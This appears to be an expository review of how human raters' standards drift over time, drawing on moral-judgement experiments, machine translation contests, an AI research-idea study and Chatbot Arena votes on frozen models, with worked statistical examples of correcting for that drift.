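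For the severity comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments as anchors, each with more than 200 annotations. The human ratings were first described in 2020, and the AI ratings are from 2026. If people have become quicker to call a comment hateful since then, part of the measured gap between human raters and the AI models is human drift. If people have become slower to do so, the true gap is larger than measured. Finding out would require a new group of people to rate the same 70 comments.

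## Experiments on rare and repeated wrongdoing

In laboratory experiments, people tend to judge more harshly when wrongdoing becomes rare, and more leniently when they encounter the same wrongdoing again. Moral standards can therefore shift while the material stays the same. Both effects could affect a long-running panel, because AI models may behave better over time and raters see the same anchors in every round.

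### When unethical proposals become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board for research on people. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which the researchers had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from 1 to 7 by more than 350 Americans. In one ambiguous proposal, the experimenters would hand people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

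Half the students saw a mix in which a third of the proposals were unethical throughout the experiment. For the others, the share fell in steps from a third to about 4%. By the end, this second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the first group judged them as before. The students apparently never saw the same proposal twice, so the comparison is between different proposals that the earlier raters had scored alike.

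Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. When examples of a category become rare, people widen the category to include cases they used to leave out. The same thing happened when students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue.

| Task | People | Share of the target category | Effect (95% interval) |
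|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| Blue dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Blue dots, with a warning | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
| Blue dots, sudden drop | 37 | 50% to 6% | 15.3 (11.0 to 19.5) |
| Blue dots, increase | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 (−12.3 to −4.1) |

The last column gives a coefficient for how differently the two groups' verdicts changed over a session. Positive values mean the category widened, and the negative value means it narrowed. The intervals make chance an unlikely explanation, but the coefficients don't show how many extra proposals the students rejected, and their sizes can't be compared across different kinds of material.

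The warning told students that blue dots would become less common. In a further experiment with 91 students, some were told to give a dot the same answer if they saw it again, and others were also told that the five most consistent people would win $10. The coefficient was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. So asking for consistency didn't help on its own, but adding the bonus made the effect about 30% smaller than with no instruction. Levari and colleagues tried these remedies only on dots, so the remedies may work better or worse on ethical judgements.

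### Why people widen the category

One explanation is that people keep track of how often they say yes. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed 51 people who did the dot task online, once with feedback on every answer and once without. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, but fewer with it.

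Lyu and colleagues suggest that someone without feedback notices that they are pressing "blue" less often, suspects that they have become too strict, and compensates. They suggest that someone with feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and becomes more reluctant to press "blue". *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar pattern when people searched for a T among Ls. When Ts were rare, the 106 people with feedback missed more of them, and the 98 without feedback reported more Ts that weren't there.

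Another explanation is range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe. It holds that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among the other items. With equal weights, which are an assumption here,

perceived badness = ½ × position in the range + ½ × share of items that are less bad

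Suppose a proposal falls halfway between the best and the worst in a set that is one-third ethical, one-third ambiguous and one-third unethical. Half the others are less bad, so its perceived badness is 0.5. If only 4% of the set is unethical and the rest is split evenly between ethical and ambiguous, 72% of the others are less bad, and its perceived badness rises to 0.61. A reviewer who rejects anything above 0.55 would now reject it.

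The formula also implies a remedy, which is to make the few remaining unethical proposals much worse than before. The ambiguous proposal then falls lower in the range, and at 0.28 of the way up, its perceived badness returns to 0.5. Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect shrank or disappeared when Levari (2022) widened the range of the rare category in this way.

They also point out that nobody knows whether the change lasts or depends only on what people have just seen. If it depends on recent answers, an evaluator can control it by choosing the mix in each batch. If it lasts, a panel will keep its stricter standard from one year to the next, whatever the next batch contains.

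### Mixed results from replications

Some, but not all, replications have found the colour effect. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced it. In a March 2026 comment on *Prevalence-induced concept change*, FORRT's call for replications, a researcher says they easily recomputed the first dot result from the original data, but that a student failed to reproduce it with new participants online. Lyu and colleagues had also worked online and found the effect, so running the study online doesn't by itself explain the failure.

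Clearer Thinking, which replicates published psychology experiments, repeated a version about body size in 2024. In the original study, 419 young women became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. The replication, with 201 women, found a coefficient of 0.53, which was not statistically significant, compared with 3.85 in the original. Clearer Thinking blames the design it copied from the original study, because participants saw very few bodies in the range where their verdicts were most likely to change.

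The effect is also weak in medical images. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 professionals looked for abnormal white blood cells while the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. Without feedback, neither group's standard changed significantly. This may be partly because the abnormal cells never became as rare as the targets in the original experiments. *How one block of trials influences the next* found only a weak, non-significant widening of the category when online volunteers judged skin lesions without feedback.

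Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from earlier research that the effect is weaker and less consistent than people's tendency to miss rare targets. They find it most robust when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are and have no clear standard to apply. All three conditions are likely to apply to a panel judging whether a chatbot's reply is manipulative. But none of these replications used the research proposals, the original materials most similar to AI answers.

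Raters on the same panel may also differ in how susceptible they are. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect. If younger members become stricter and older ones don't, the panel's average drift will depend on its mix of ages.

### Wrongdoing that people have seen before

In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted news headlines to 607 people in the United States, five a day for 15 days. The headlines included eight false ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company that harmed animals. Participants replied to each text by rating how interesting the headline was. On day 16, they rated how unethical the behaviour was in these eight headlines and in eight new ones, on a scale from 0 to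 100. Counting this final survey, they saw each repeated headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

The repeated wrongdoings received an average rating of 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. After adjusting for differences between people and headlines, Pillai and colleagues estimate the drop at 1.43 points. The standardised effect, which is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of individual drops, is 0.12. If the drops follow a bell curve, about 55% of people rated the repeated wrongdoings as milder and 45% as worse. In earlier laboratory experiments by Effron, where the viewings were only minutes apart, the drop was 3 points and the standardised effect was 0.25.

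The researchers call this the moral repetition effect and attribute it mainly to weaker anger. Participants also rated how angry each wrongdoing made them and how unusual it seemed. Weaker anger statistically accounted for 0.97 points of the drop, and a weaker sense that the wrongdoing was unusual accounted for another 0.25. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers controlled how often people saw the headlines but not how angry they felt.

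Each further viewing had less effect than the one before. In the best-fitting model, each doubling of the number of viewings lowered the rating by about 0.55 points, so going from one viewing to two had the same effect as going from eight to sixteen.

*Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* provides separate support for the effect. It is a registered report, meaning the researchers fixed their methods in advance. With a new and larger set of false headlines, people again condemned misinformation less when they had seen it before.

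Repetition may not make every fault look milder, though. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one annotator felt they were growing more annoyed, although the labels showed no net shift. The other annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose in a batch with more papers from 2026, whereas prevalence-induced concept change would predict a fall. This evidence comes from only two people, but members of a values panel might likewise tire of a chatbot's habitual apologies while getting used to its more serious faults.

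### How familiar anchors can bias a correction

None of these experiments involved a panel rating AI models over several years, so applying their results to one is an inference. As models misbehave less, raters may start to count milder faults as violations. A lecturing tone might pass unnoticed in a batch full of dangerous instructions but stand out in a batch without any. Anchors mixed in with the new answers should reveal this shift. But anchors that show bad behaviour may also look milder each time raters see them, and this doesn't happen to the new answers.

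On a panel's 1-to-10 scale, the drop in the texting experiment corresponds to about 0.13 points and the drop in the laboratory experiment to about 0.27. Suppose familiarity makes the anchors look 0.2 points better, while the rarity of bad answers has made the panel 0.3 points harsher on everything.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.4 |
| Anchors, rated again by the same people | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
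| Anchors, if nobody had seen them before | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 |

The newer model's true gain is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 points. An evaluator who uses the familiar anchors will think the panel has become only 0.1 points harsher and report a gain of 0.5. If the panel's general standard hadn't changed, the anchors' scores would rise by 0.2, and the evaluator would wrongly subtract 0.2 from the model's gain. If the panel had become 0.2 points harsher, the anchors' scores would stay the same and the evaluator would report no drift.

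The bias would be smaller with the estimates from Pillai and colleagues than in this example. An anchor would look about 0.05 points better at its second viewing and 0.13 points better at its sixth, compared with the first. Its rating would change by only about 0.01 points between the fifth and sixth viewings, so the bias mostly affects comparisons with the first year. Many panels could not detect a bias of this size, given the standard error of 0.20 in the earlier example of a corrected gain. It would matter more for a large panel that reports small gains, or if the effect were as strong as in the laboratory.

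A real panel might differ. A year between rounds may let members' anger recover, whereas Pillai and colleagues measured the effect within days. Panel members also give a moral verdict the first time, while the people who received the texts only said how interesting each headline was. Members who remember their verdict may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the anchor look stable even if their standard had changed.

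### A constant share of bad answers

The students who saw a steady mix of proposals didn't change their standard, so an evaluator could keep the mix of answers steady too. Suppose 20% of the answers in the first round were bad, but only 4% of this year's 1,000 new answers are. Adding 200 bad answers brings the share back to 20%, since 240 of the 1,200 are now bad. The evaluator has to decide which answers are bad by the first round's standard, because the current panel's standard may have shifted. Some of the added answers should be as bad as the worst in the first round, to keep the range of severity constant.

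This requires a fifth more ratings and exposes the panel to more unpleasant material. It also controls only what members see at work, so their standards may still rise if they use chatbots at home and get used to better answers there.

### Feedback and its side effects

Feedback stops people from widening the category, but it can make them miss serious cases. In experiments by Lyu, Levari and colleagues, participants given feedback sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue once blue was rare. In a simulated baggage check they cite, people missed a far larger share of guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when half did. For a safety panel, overlooking a rare dangerous answer is probably worse than flagging a mildly annoying one.

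Telling the panel that bad answers are rare could make raters less willing to flag them. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an experiment in which knowing that abnormal cells were rare made people more reluctant to report them, even when they got no feedback.

A shorter intervention is to start each round with a practice block that contains many bad items, and give feedback only there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes research in which such blocks made people more willing to report rare targets in later blocks without feedback. The practice block would need the same mix every year, because *How one block of trials influences the next* found that a practice block with few targets made people less willing to report them afterwards.

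All of this requires correct verdicts, which don't exist when panel members give their own moral opinions. The evaluator could instead show members how they rated similar answers last year. That would probably make them more consistent, but it would also discourage them from changing their minds when they have good reasons to.

### Anchors that each rater sees only once

To avoid the familiarity bias, an evaluator can rotate the anchors between groups of raters. With two rounds, the evaluator splits the panel and the anchors each in half.

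| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor set 1 | Group A | Group B |
| Anchor set 2 | Group B | Group A |

Every anchor is rated in both years, but no rater sees the same anchor twice. If group B is 0.5 points harsher than group A, set 1 seems to get 0.5 points worse and set 2 seems to get 0.5 points better, so the difference cancels out in the average. Six rounds would need six groups and six sets. Only a sixth of the panel would then rate each anchor per year, making its score less precise, so the evaluator would need more anchors in total.

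The evaluator can also measure the bias directly by having some raters score an anchor they have seen before while others score it for the first time in the same year. The gap between their scores estimates the effect of familiarity, provided the groups are otherwise alike. If ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 2,100 repeat ratings and 2,100 first-time ratings would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.13 points. A panel of 100 could collect that many if each member rated 21 familiar anchors and 21 new ones.

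Raters can still get used to a type of fault without seeing the same answer twice. Pillai and colleagues expect the repetition effect to extend to different descriptions of the same wrongdoing, though they haven't tested this. A panel that has read hundreds of flattering replies may find flattery less objectionable even in an anchor it has never seen. The panel would then also rate flattery in a new model's answers less harshly. The change in the anchor's score would therefore reflect real drift, and correcting for it would be right.

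## Machine translation and research ideas judged over time

An evaluator can avoid correcting for drift between rounds by having one group of people judge the old and new systems together. Researchers in machine translation did this with systems from contests five years apart. A more recent study of AI-generated research ideas kept the rounds separate and used one repeated idea to correct for drift.

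### One crowd for translations from 2007 and 2012

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems every year since 2006. From 2007, its judges ranked five translations of the same sentence from best to worst. These rankings show which system won in a given year, but not whether it was better than the winner five years earlier.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, collected new ratings of old translations. They took the output of the best systems from the 2007 and 2012 contests, for seven language pairs, and had close to a thousand people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk rate it in a single campaign. Workers saw one translation at a time, with the two years mixed together. In some tasks they rated how far they agreed that the text was fluent, and in others that it expressed the meaning of a reference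 translation. They answered with an unnumbered slider, which gave a score from 0 to 100.

To find careless workers, the researchers put ten damaged copies into each batch of 100 translations. For the fluency task they inserted stray words, and for the meaning task they deleted a phrase. Only 321 of 557 fluency workers and 283 of 542 meaning workers scored the damaged copies reliably lower than the originals. The researchers discarded everyone else's ratings.

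Each batch also contained ten exact repeats, which tested workers against their own earlier answers. Only eight of the workers who had passed the first test gave the repeats a significantly different average score from the originals. This is a weak test of stability. An original and its repeat were at least 40 items apart, which took only about ten minutes at 13 to 18 seconds per translation. Ten repeats are also too few to detect a moderate change. If the differences between a worker's two scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would have to move by about 14 points to be significant.

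The researchers also standardised each worker's scores, to allow for differences in severity:

standardised score = (score − worker's average) / standard deviation of the worker's scores

An 80 from a worker whose scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10 has a standardised score of 1.0, and so does a 60 from a worker whose scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. A follow-up paper, *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015), used the method on all the systems in two of the 2012 contests. One English-to-Spanish system had a raw average of 60.4 for meaning, behind two others at 61.4 and 61.5. After standardisation, it was level with the 61.4 system and slightly ahead of the 61.5 system, presumably because harsher workers had rated it.

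Standardising works across years only if each worker rates systems from both years. Suppose a panel rates the old model in year 1 and the new model in year 2, and the evaluator standardises each year separately. This sets both averages to zero, which removes any real improvement along with the drift.

### Correcting for harder texts

The 2007 and 2012 contests had used different texts, and a difference in difficulty can invalidate a comparison. Graham and colleagues cite the 1966 ALPAC report, which found machine translations from ten years earlier more readable than recent ones, but the earlier systems had translated simple, selected texts.

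To measure the difference in difficulty, the 2014 study had a single current system translate both sets of texts, and workers rated those translations too. The calculation was

gain = (2012 winner − 2007 winner) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)

For fluency, the 2012 winners scored 4.5 points higher on average than the 2007 winners, and the current system scored 5.9 points lower on the 2012 texts than on the 2007 texts. Adding these differences gives a gain of 10.4 points. For meaning, the differences were 2.0 and 8.3 points, for a gain of 10.3.

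| Language pair | Fluency: raw change | Fluency: gain | Meaning: raw change | Meaning: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | +9.7 | 22.1 | +5.7 | 20.6 |
| German to English | +2.2 | 9.6 | +3.3 | 14.3 |
| French to English | +2.4 | 10.3 | −1.2 | 7.5 |
| Spanish to English | 0.0 | 9.2 | −3.3 | 7.8 |
| English to Spanish | +8.6 | 12.4 | +4.7 | 11.8 |
| English to French | +6.9 | 8.8 | +5.1 | 7.4 |
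| English to German | +1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Much of the gain therefore depends on the correction for difficulty. For Spanish to English, the 2007 winner conveyed the meaning better, and the apparent progress comes entirely from correcting for the harder texts.

The correction could also be too large. The 2007 texts had been available for longer, so the current system may have had some of them in its training data and translated them unusually well. Czech to English looks the most suspicious, because the current system's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell from 52.3 on the 2007 texts to 25.0 on the 2012 texts. For Spanish to English, it fell only from 51.2 to 38.3. Graham and colleagues suggest instead that harder texts cause more trouble in language pairs that are already difficult. Without Czech, the average gain would be 8.4 points for fluency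 and 8.6 for meaning, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on it.

People who evaluate AI values can avoid this problem by giving old and new models the same questions.

### What joint judging costs

The same crowd judged both winners in one campaign, so neither panel turnover nor a gradual change in raters' severity could have produced the gain. This comparison is possible only if someone has kept the old outputs. WMT releases its systems' translations, and *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems in the 2026 data alone.

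Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024), in *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, note that researchers usually compare systems from the same campaign, and cite the 2014 study as an exception. Their own archive would suit a similar study. They ran the same sentences through Google Translate every week from May 2018 to March 2024, so a panel could compare versions years apart without correcting for difficulty. So far, though, they have assumed that newer versions are better, because companies test changes on people before release, and they acknowledge that this might not always be true.

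Rejudging every earlier system also takes more work each year. If one new system arrives each year, the panel will have made 55 assessments after ten years instead of 10. At the roughly $30 per system that Graham and colleagues paid, that is $1,650 instead of $300, which is still cheap. The difference could be large for a panel of professionals, so the evaluator might rejudge only a few of the old systems.

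Joint judging also measures progress only by the current panel's standard. The ten-point gain measures how much better the 2012 winners seemed to the 2014 study's raters. Readers in 2007, who were used to worse translations, might have seen a different gap. With moral judgements, the direction could even reverse. Suppose the 2023 panel thought a chatbot prudent for declining to discuss a user's medication. If the 2026 panel finds that response patronising and prefers a newer model's frank answer, the joint comparison will show an improvement that the first panel would have called a decline. Researchers could detect this disagreement only from the first panel's original ratings.

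### Contests that change their own method

WMT has two decades of human ratings, but they don't form a single series. Judges used five-point scales in 2006 and then rankings. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), WMT adopted scores from 0 to 100 in 2016 and a system in which raters mark and classify each error in 2021. In a simpler version that came next, raters mark errors as minor or major and then give a score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) notes that a high score is good on the 0–100 scale but bad on the error scale, where each minor error adds one point and each major error adds five.

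The organisers had reason to change because judges agreed little with each other on the rankings, with a kappa of only 0.26 in 2013. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes human evaluation as in an "arms race" with translation quality, because noise in the raters' judgments can hide the differences between good systems.

The raters also changed. Most early raters were researchers who had entered the contest, and they slightly favoured their own systems. Crowdworkers later did much of the scoring. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) cites research in which crowdworkers were more accepting of subtle errors than professional translators, and another study in which rankings changed when professionals rated the same translations. If a contest replaces crowdworkers with professionals, scores could therefore fall even when the translations are just as good.

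In the 2025 contest, the type of rater depended on the language. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, list professional translators for Estonian, linguists and students for Czech, and a paid online crowd for Ukrainian. They also chose harder texts, and they warn against comparing absolute scores across languages. They added a fixed control task that every rater for a given language completes, which lets analysts estimate each rater's severity. If later contests reused those tasks with the same rating method, the tasks could also serve as anchors for comparing contests.

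A change in the number of translations on the screen can be mistaken for years of progress. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored Japanese translations from nine systems and one human translator, with one to four versions on the screen at a time. Showing two versions instead of one raised every average score by 5.0 to 10.7 points out of 100. The mean rise was 6.8 points, about two-thirds of the five-year gain in the 2014 study. The human translator's average rose from 75.5 to 81.2, although the translations were the same.

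The weakest system gained the most. It had trailed the leader by 22.4 points when raters saw one version at a time, but it trailed that same system by 16.7 in the new scores. Subtracting a constant from the new scores would therefore not restore the old ones. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three versions because it is faster and raters agree more, and WMT planned to switch to contrastive evaluation in 2026. Both changes may well be improvements, but a rise in scores from 2025 to 2026 would not show that translation had improved.

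### Research ideas in two rounds

The alternative to joint judging is to correct the scores with anchors, which statisticians call a difference-in-differences correction. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used this correction in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* to test whether an AI system proposed better research ideas after they tuned it to scientists' ratings.

Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, six came from the AI system. The seventh came from a recent paper by other people in or near the participant's field, and it appeared in both rounds. All seven had the same format, and participants didn't know that one would appear again. They scored each idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

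In the first round, an automated evaluator picked the six AI ideas from a pool of 100, using weights the researchers had chosen. The researchers then refitted the evaluator to first-round ratings from 41 faculty members and used it to pick six ideas from the same pool for the second round.

| | Change in average overall score |
|---|---|
| AI ideas | +0.29 |
| Repeated human idea | +0.44 |
| AI ideas after correction | −0.156 (95% interval −0.766 to 0.454) |

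Without the repeated idea, the tuning would have seemed to help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappears once one accounts for drift in the participants' standards.

As with any anchor, scores for the human idea may have drifted differently from scores for the AI ideas, especially since the human ideas came from published, cited papers and scored much higher. But participants who had scored the human idea highly did not change their scores more or less than those who had scored it poorly. Familiarity may also have raised the repeated idea's score, in which case the correction would subtract too much.

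### Drift or inconsistency

The paper's evidence of drift is weak, despite its title. The repeated idea's score rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in eight ways, with different rules for removing outliers, and the rise was statistically significant in only one. Removing a single participant lowered the rise to 0.31, which implies that this person had raised their score by eight or nine points out of ten.

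The evidence of inconsistency is much stronger. The overall score had a test–retest reliability of about 0.59, and the researchers calculated that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before they could confidently call it a real change of opinion.

This noise carries over into the correction. The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.31 points for the corrected change, and the repeated idea's change has a standard error of about 0.28. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if that gain were nearly 0.9 points, three times the raw gain. The interval for the corrected change also includes +0.29, which would be the right answer if the participants hadn't drifted. So drift may have produced the apparent gain, or the gain may have been real but the anchor too noisy to confirm it.

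More anchors would have helped, and the study had some that the correction didn't use. On average, 2.78 of each participant's six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which makes about 175 repeated ratings in addition to the 63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas that appeared in only one round improved by 0.57 points, or 0.12 after correction with the human idea. All the AI ideas together improved by 0.29, which implies that the repeated ones hardly changed.

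That calculation is rough because it assumes that the amount of overlap was unrelated to how a person's ratings changed. The second selection also relied on first-round ratings, so it may have favoured ideas that had scored high by chance, and their scores would then tend to fall. Still, with the repeated AI ideas as anchors, most of the 0.57-point gain might remain. Zhang and colleagues have published the survey responses, so anyone can check this.

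A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds. Their scores rose by 0.13 points, with an interval of −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this as some evidence that repeating the survey doesn't raise scores by itself, but the interval includes the 0.44 they were trying to explain. The interval is also narrower than the main study's, which had more than twice as many people but only one repeated human idea each. Chatbot evaluators can use many frozen models, whose versions do not change, as anchors.

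The researchers also tested whether participants' priorities had changed, by estimating how strongly each criterion predicted the overall score and whether this differed between rounds. Applicability and clarity had the largest weights in the combined data, and none of the eight weights changed significantly. The abstract's description of the priorities as stable is too strong, because a study this size could miss a modest change and three weeks is a short time. A values panel that collects separate scores for honesty and kindness could run the same test.

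The second round could have answered the question about the AI system more directly if each participant had rated both selections of AI ideas, mixed together. Because the selections overlapped, each participant would have rated about nine ideas instead of seven, and the human idea would have been unnecessary. To avoid raters who were already familiar with the ideas, colleagues from the same labs who had missed the first round could have done the rating. Their scores would show which selection was better by a single standard, but only repeated ratings from the original participants could show whether those participants had drifted.

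## Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models

The study of research ideas used one repeated human idea per participant, with a gap of about three weeks. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI models, has collected more than five million votes since 2023, many of them on models that never changed. Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, to test whether voters had become harsher.

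### Blind votes and four buttons

A visitor to Arena types any request and gets side-by-side answers from two models that Arena has chosen, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can then pick A, pick B, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because a large public is unlikely to follow one grading rubric. The fourth button adds an absolute rating, because choosing it means that neither answer was good enough. Arena therefore has absolute and comparative judgements from the same people about the same answers, so researchers can check whether only one kind drifts.

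Hiding the names matters because people's ratings depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a description of a model before they used it. For two-thirds of them, the description was of a stronger or weaker model than the real one. Before starting work, those who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, even though the description did not affect the quality of the work. A panel that knows which model it is rating could give a well-advertised release higher scores for the same reason.

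### One level for each pair of models

Chen and colleagues counted 106 of the 129 models on Arena in this period as frozen. Thirty-three were dated versions that a company had published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 had published weights. The researchers excluded the other 23 because the model behind the name could change. That left 2,231 pairs of frozen models, which received 70% of the votes.

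The main regression is

chance of a "both are bad" vote = usual level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

The usual level, which statisticians call a fixed effect, is a separate number for each pair of models. It accounts for their quality, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed.

Without the fixed effects, the arrival of better models could mask a stricter standard among voters. Suppose voters reject both answers from a weak pair of models 20% of the time in 2023 and 30% in 2024. A stronger pair joins in 2024 and accounts for two-thirds of that year's votes, and voters reject both of its answers 15% of the time. The overall rejection rate is still 20% in 2024, although voters have become harsher on the only pair they saw in both years.

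Of all votes on Arena, 19.4% were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% were in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

### Harsher verdicts, same preferences

For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18.

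| | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

A decisive vote picks A or B. The last row covers pairs whose strengths clearly differ. Chen and colleagues decided which model was stronger using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses against all opponents.

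Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. "Both are bad" votes became more common in every pair, rising on average from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rise was roughly 1.5 points a month. The pairs share models and probably voters, so they are not independent tests, but the change is visible without fitting a regression.

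The figure of 1.71 points a month is less suitable for describing the whole period. Over fifteen months it would add up to 26 points. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the rate for the same pairs was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level in December 2023 and 17.8 points above it in August 2024, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. They give an annual rise of about 21 points, but the monthly estimates suggest about 14. The figures differ because 92% of the votes came from 2024, when the rate rose faster.

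The median pair, weighted by votes, stayed on the site for only 2.1 months. The long-run estimate is therefore a chain of short, overlapping comparisons, and small errors can accumulate along it, as they do in national tests. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month, but still well above zero.

There is good evidence that preferences held steady in 2024, but not that they did in 2023. In the first months, when there were few votes and few models, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 points below its starting level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4 and 6 points below that level. It had no trend in 2024. The 95% interval for its total change between January and August allows a move of at most 1.9 points in either direction, whereas "both are bad" verdicts gained about 14 points over those months.

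That interval also limits how careless the voters could have become. If some of them had started to pick A or B at random, the stronger model's share would have moved towards 50%. About 12% of decisive votes would have to become random to lower that share by 1.9 points from 66.5%, so carelessness on a larger scale is unlikely.

### Why the threshold can move without changing the winner

In the threshold model that Chen and colleagues use, a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below the voter's private threshold. Raising that threshold removes some decisive votes. This leaves the stronger model's winning share unchanged only if it would have won the lost votes about as often as it wins the others.

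A common statistical model of choice has this property exactly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) applies it to later Arena votes and treats "both are bad" as a third option alongside the two answers. Each option has a weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In this example, the stronger answer has a weight of 2, the weaker one has a weight of 1, and there are no ties.

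| Weight of "both are bad" | Both are bad | Stronger wins | Weaker wins | Stronger model's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 56% | 28% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 29% | 48% | 24% | 67% |

Other assumptions give nearly the same result. If the quality of each model's answers follows a bell curve and the threshold is sharp, a similar rise in rejections would increase the stronger model's share by about one point, too little to detect in the Arena data.

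But drift can affect a ranking if the platform counts "both are bad" as a draw. Chen and colleagues do this in their own ratings. *CoArena* (2026), which proposes a similar platform for AI agents, does too, although it also stores the verdict separately as a judgement of quality. Suppose 64% of votes are decisive and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them. Counting every other vote as half a win, it scores 60.7%, which corresponds to a lead of about 75 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If 14% of all votes then move from decisive to "both are bad", its score falls to 58.3% and its lead to about 58 points. The two models now look closer in quality, even though the voters' preferences haven't changed. Leaving "both are bad" votes out of the ranking would avoid this.

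### Harder prompts, changed settings and new layouts

Voters may be rejecting more answers because they are asking harder questions. This is a serious alternative explanation because Arena doesn't set the prompts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws on sites like this depend more on how difficult and subjective the request is than on how evenly matched the models are, and the same could be true of rejections.

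The public log contains no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for difficulty, such as whether it required problem solving. One AI model assigned all the tags afterwards using the same written criteria, so the tags shouldn't have drifted. Adjusting for these prompt characteristics lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The trend was 1.30 for easy, single-turn prompts in English, and it was positive in each of the seven most common languages.

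The best check would be to follow identical prompts. For prompts flagged in the log as recurring often, the trend was 1.61, but with a standard error of 0.96 it could be anything from slightly below zero to about 3.5. The mix of prompts within this group could also have changed.

Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. They assume, however, that even a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If it could explain 10%, the multiple would fall to 2.7. The measured features are also crude, since a riddle and a research problem could both be tagged as problem solving.

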